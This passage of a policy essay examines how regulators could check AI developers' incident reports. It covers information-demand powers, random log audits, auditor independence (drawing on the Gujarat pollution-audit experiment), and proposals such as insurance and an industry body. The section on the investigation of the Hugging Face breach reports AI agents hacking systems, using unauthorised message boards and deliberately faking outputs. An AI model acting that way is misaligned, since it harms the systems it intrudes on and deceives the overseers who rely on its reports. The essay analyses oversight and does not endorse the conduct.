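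In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues list evasion among the difficulties with registration and warn that the criteria for registering may not match risk. Both are fair objections to relying on a register alone. As an example of the second, a small model with access to a company's servers might cause more harm than a large one that only answers questions.

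### Powers to demand information

Regulators can sometimes fill these gaps by demanding records. In December 2026 the main powers that could reach AI developers were these:

| Authority | Power | Use |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can require documents and information, and evaluate a model itself | Its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after their hacking incidents |
| California's Attorney General | Can subpoena records in an investigation | Such investigations are usually confidential |
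| California's Office of Emergency Services | No inspection power under SB 53 | Not applicable |
| New York and Illinois | Laws take effect on 1 January 2027 | Too early |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Can order companies to answer questions, even without suspecting an offence | Used on several AI companies, including in 2025 over companion chatbots |

The European power is the strongest, because the Commission can fine a provider for refusing a request or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. However, the Commission can punish an omission only if it asked for the missing information. The Federal Trade Commission also has broad powers, but its job is to protect consumers and competition, so it might have no reason to ask about an agent that never left a developer's network.

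A federal bill introduced in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights. Kwon and Casper point out a circular problem: the department could demand this information from any company the law covered, but it might not know that the law covered a company until it had seen the information. The same problem affects any power to obtain information only by requesting it, since officials must already suspect that something exists to ask for it.

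Sharing reports would let authorities compare what a developer told each of them. SB 53 lets California send incident reports to the federal government and appropriate state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security, according to Counsel Stack. New York's office may pass reports to other government bodies. Officials could then notice if a developer told New York about an incident but not California, though comparing reports would not reveal what was missing if the developer gave both states the same incomplete account.

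If requests were routine, a regulator wouldn't need to suspect a developer before asking for its logs. Each quarter, it could pick a few days at random and require every registered developer to produce its complete agent logs for those days, whose hashes the regulator would already have. If a developer had deleted or doctored the records for five days in a 100-day period, a request for one random day would have a 5% chance of exposing it, and a request for five different days would have about a 23% chance. The developer couldn't know in advance which days the regulator would pick.

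## Who does the checking, and who pays

Few regulators have the staff to read the logs they demand, so laws often leave that work to a private auditor. The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so if it dislikes an audit, it can hire someone more lenient the next year.

Suppose an auditor has four clients and expects each to bring in $2 million a year in profit for five years. A harsh report would lose it one client, worth $10 million, while getting caught writing a lenient report would lose it all four, worth $40 million. The lenient report is more profitable unless the chance of getting caught is at least 25%. An auditor with 20 such clients would be risking $200 million, so a 5% chance would be enough to keep it honest. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a specialist AI auditor will be closer to the auditor with four clients.

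An auditor is independent if it can report a bad result without losing money, work or future access. Independence is separate from competence, the ability to recognise a problem, and from access to the evidence. For example, a court-appointed accountant might be independent and have every log but not understand what the agents were doing, while a university researcher might understand this but be able to examine only the model on sale.

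### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Starting in 1996, a court-ordered scheme required plants likely to pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent the results to the plant and the state's pollution control board. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

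But plants could still shop around for auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left 240 under the usual one. The new system ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

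- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks (repeat measurements by a second party) on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so the average was still 45,000.

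At the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. Auditors there had put only 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulates, while the back-checks put 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings sat just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

| | Usual audits | New audits |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
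| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors placed within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The back-checks didn't find the bunching seen in the plants' reports, which rules out the possibility that plants were cleaning up just enough to comply. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported fewer readings within the limit at plants under the new system than at plants under the usual one. So the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the new system. These firms already had the skill and access to measure pollution correctly, but the usual system gave them little reason to do it.

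About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution, and the small difference in air pollution could easily have been chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the researchers' own network, reports a 28% fall in "air and water pollutants", which overstates the result for air.

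The overall figure also depends on a few very dirty plants. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The dirtiest plants cleaned up most, probably because they had most to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

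The new system did little to make reporting more complete. Around 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit report in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that under the usual system the dirtiest plants were among them. All the plants also knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls harder that day. An AI developer that knows which week its evaluators will arrive has the same opportunity.

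### Which part worked, and whether it would work elsewhere

Every plant under the experiment's new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them one at a time.

Accuracy pay started a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at these plants had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. This suggests the bonuses made auditors more truthful, but none of these plants continued without bonuses, so something else that changed that year could be responsible. Back-checks may also help, though the evidence is weaker. Auditors under the usual system reported more accurately if a college had recently back-checked one of their plants. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation for the more accurate reporting,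 since firms that earned the extra money didn't become more honest at their other plants.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the measurements, and back-checks deter little if a reputation for leniency still wins customers. They infer this rather than demonstrate it, but it is a good reason not to copy only the cheapest part.

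3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that Gujarat's board approved the changes in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. J-PAL describes software that assigns auditors at random across the state, with plants paying a fixed price. 3ie adds that India's national clean-air programme encourages other states to follow. Neither account describes a second trial. Adoption by other governments shows that officials found the result convincing, but not whether the effect would be as large elsewhere or whether it lasted in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues warned that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors after a few years.

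gulzar05 (2015), a personal blog, makes a different objection: the old system was so bad that almost any reform would have looked good against it. Some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random to small public works. The criticism is fair as far as the size of the effect goes, and an 80% drop in false reports would be a surprising result in a market with better supervision. It is less of a problem for the basic finding, because AI developers also choose their own evaluators, and nobody regularly repeats the evaluators' work.

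### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The most detailed outside check on an AI incident so far followed the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI asked METR for an analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. Two of them came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

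Few outsiders have had such good access to a developer's records as these investigators. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, says OpenAI supplied about 1,300 agent transcripts with the raw reasoning, arranged conversations with staff, and paid no fee. The investigators were also competent enough to work out how the agents had organised themselves and to find that more than 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately faked.

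The agreement covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. It did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or how well the company investigated and planned its repairs. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Mission Local gives a longer window, starting on 26 June, but also concludes that the investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted properly on what it knew.

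Before the investigation, METR had asked for a broader one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wanted investigators to find out what drove such misbehaviour and how that arose from the way the company trained and used its models. The agreement with OpenAI allowed a good answer to the first question but did not cover the second.

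The investigators also couldn't run the main model, an unreleased one that OpenAI had since blocked access to, even for its own researchers. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity, and the unreleased model for most of the rest. Readers discussing the report on LessWrong, under the title *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, pointed out other limits. OpenAI first planned for two days on site, though it later invited the team back twice. The team also relied on AI to read the transcripts, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. OpenAI paid for the computing, which cost roughly $400,000. In one case the AI reader failed to say clearly that an agent had acted deceptively, though the investigators saw no sign that this failure was deliberate.

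A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times, says OpenAI "dictated the terms of the audit". Some LessWrong readers went further and said nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and deny the investigators access next time.

That goes too far, because the report contains much that embarrasses OpenAI and states that, except where noted, the company redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. The report is good evidence about what the agents did in one week of July, but it is no evidence either way about what the company did. For example, The Next Web, citing a Reuters report of 4 September, says that OpenAI officials had learned of the agents on DseWiki weeks earlier but had not made the incident public. Investigators of the July attack had no reason to look into that.

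### Checks that laws and companies have promised

From 2028, Illinois will require yearly independent audits, which The Paypers describes as safety compliance audits. A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what it promised. A developer that promised little could pass easily, so the quality of the audit depends partly on that of the safety framework. If developers also choose and pay the auditor, Illinois will have much the same arrangement as Gujarat had before 2015. The state could improve that arrangement cheaply by paying a second team to repeat a random sample of each auditor's work.

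California's SB 53 requires no audit, though Senator Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year. Another California bill, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would let the public report misconduct by them. Enrolment would give the state a list of auditors, but wouldn't by itself test their competence or change who pays them.

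SB 813 would let the state license private bodies to certify AI developers. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes the April 2026 version, in which participation was voluntary and companies that took part could gain protection in lawsuits. It is unclear whether the bill became law, because the Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says it failed this session, while a September report says the governor signed it. Under the bill, a developer would typically choose and pay its certifier, and the legal protection would give it more reason to pick a lenient one. A developer that expected to fail could choose not to apply.

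New York's evaluation centre at Binghamton University is more independent, because developers won't hire it. Some of its money comes from donations, though, so it should publish the donors' names. The Paypers reports that the centre will work with the state's AI office to review the safety frameworks that companies submit. These frameworks only describe what companies promise to do, so the centre would need logs and internal models to check what they actually do. Its competence will depend on recruiting people whom developers also want to hire.

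Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer, could have the deepest access. They could see an agent misbehave on the internal network, for example. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to taking on embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Both promises are voluntary, and it isn't clear how far either company has carried them out.

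How useful the promises are will depend on the details. A government inspector at a nuclear plant works for the regulator, and the plant can't send them home, but an embedded evaluator whose access the developer can end may hesitate to publish something that would end it. Long contact also carries risks. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. Rotating evaluators every year or two would help, although each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

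### Four ways to replace the developer's own auditor

Most proposals now before American legislators would still have developers hire their own verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a pilot scheme that lets the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers under such schemes, giving the verifiers a reason to be lenient.

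A government could instead assign the auditors, as Gujarat did, and collect the fees from developers through a common pool. This is the only one of the rival schemes that has been tested in a randomised experiment. But Gujarat's back-checks relied on a standard measurement. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, whereas two competent AI auditors could honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, so paying them to match each other would reward agreement rather than accuracy.

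Back-checks would therefore work better on things auditors can count, such as how many runs in a sample of logs contain a reportable event. If the developer kept the logs and a frozen copy of the model, these checks could be more exact than in Gujarat, where pollution changed from day to day. Auditors might also need longer assignments, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex clients, because an auditor that has just learned how a company works would otherwise have to start again elsewhere.

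Government evaluators don't depend on developers' fees, and a law can give them access that no private auditor could demand. Critics usually object that governments can't hire the right people, which Thomas blames on rigid pay and recruitment rules. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that this problem can be overcome. An objection that is harder to answer is that governments have their own interests. A government that buys a developer's models, or wants its country's companies to stay ahead, may prefer not to publish a bad result. A government might also change its priorities after an election, whereas an audit firm has a business to protect.

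The Institute for Law and AI favours compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a developer's risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to assess that risk accurately even though the developer pays the premium. But insurers cap what they pay. Thomas notes that private insurers offer American nuclear plants only $500 million of cover, with a further layer from the government, compared with $750 million or more for a single airliner. Suppose an AI accident would do $50 billion of damage and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but an insurer with a $500 million cap expects to pay only $500,000 a year, so it has little reason to spend more than that on preventing the accident.

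Insurers have also struggled to judge digital risks. Thomas says cyber-insurers took decades to reduce their customers' risks, and succeeded mainly by insisting on old precautions such as prompt software updates. An insurer would be interested in near misses as warnings, but would have no particular reason to share them with a regulator. Insurance could therefore encourage developers to be more careful without making their reports to the government more complete.

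Thomas proposes an industry body under government supervision. His model is FINRA, which every American securities broker must join. FINRA writes binding rules, inspects its members and fines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the rules and can overrule FINRA. For AI, Congress would give similar powers to the Frontier Model Forum, an association that includes most leading developers, and make membership compulsory. Staff from the companies would help write the audit rules, so lack of expertise would be less of a problem. Since rivals would face the same rules, no company would lose customers by being more careful.

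The strongest objection to an industry body is that its members could protect one another. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen, each with a seat on the board. A scandal at one company could bring stricter laws for all of them, which gives members a reason to cover for a rival they would otherwise enjoy catching. Thomas recognises the danger and wants strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and a supervising agency willing to intervene. To intervene sensibly, the agency would need experts who can tell when the industry's experts are wrong, and the difficulty of hiring such people is one of the main arguments for an industry body.

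### Too few auditors, and the risk of letting them in

All these models draw on the same small group of qualified people. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of AI audit, from limited checks that rely heavily on what the company says to ones that could rule out serious deception. They consider the first level the best of current practice and the top two not yet feasible. They want accreditation for auditors and a body that audits the auditors, as exists for American accounting firms. Some of them work for organisations that would do the audits and so have an interest in the market growing, but the shortage of qualified auditors is hard to dispute.

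The shortage of qualified auditors makes it hard to find people who are both competent and independent. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have recently worked for a company that builds them. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors. If 100 people in a country could lead such an audit and 60 of them had left a developer within the past two years, a two-year cooling-off period would leave 40. The shortage also limits random assignment. If only three firms are qualified and one already advises the developer, the draw is between the other two.

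Giving auditors access also creates a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that in March one of its researchers set up a private server to run AI agents, and a software flaw silently disabled the login. The server was open to the internet for several days, and an attacker stole a key to METR's account for publicly available models. METR says some sensitive model outputs were accessible in principle, though it believes the attacker didn't reach them. The damage seems to have been small, but other auditors may hold more valuable material. If five outside organisations each held a copy of a model's weights and each had a 1% chance of having it stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 5%.

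Auditors can reduce this risk by working at the developer's premises and removing no material. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of the audit team, on site and under strict confidentiality agreements. But the auditors may then depend on the developer's computers, and the developer could watch which files they open. OpenAI's investigators worked on site and used OpenAI's own models to read the transcripts. A regulator could keep the security benefit and preserve more of the auditors' independence by installing its own machines at the developer's site and having auditors check each log against the hash the developer sent months earlier.
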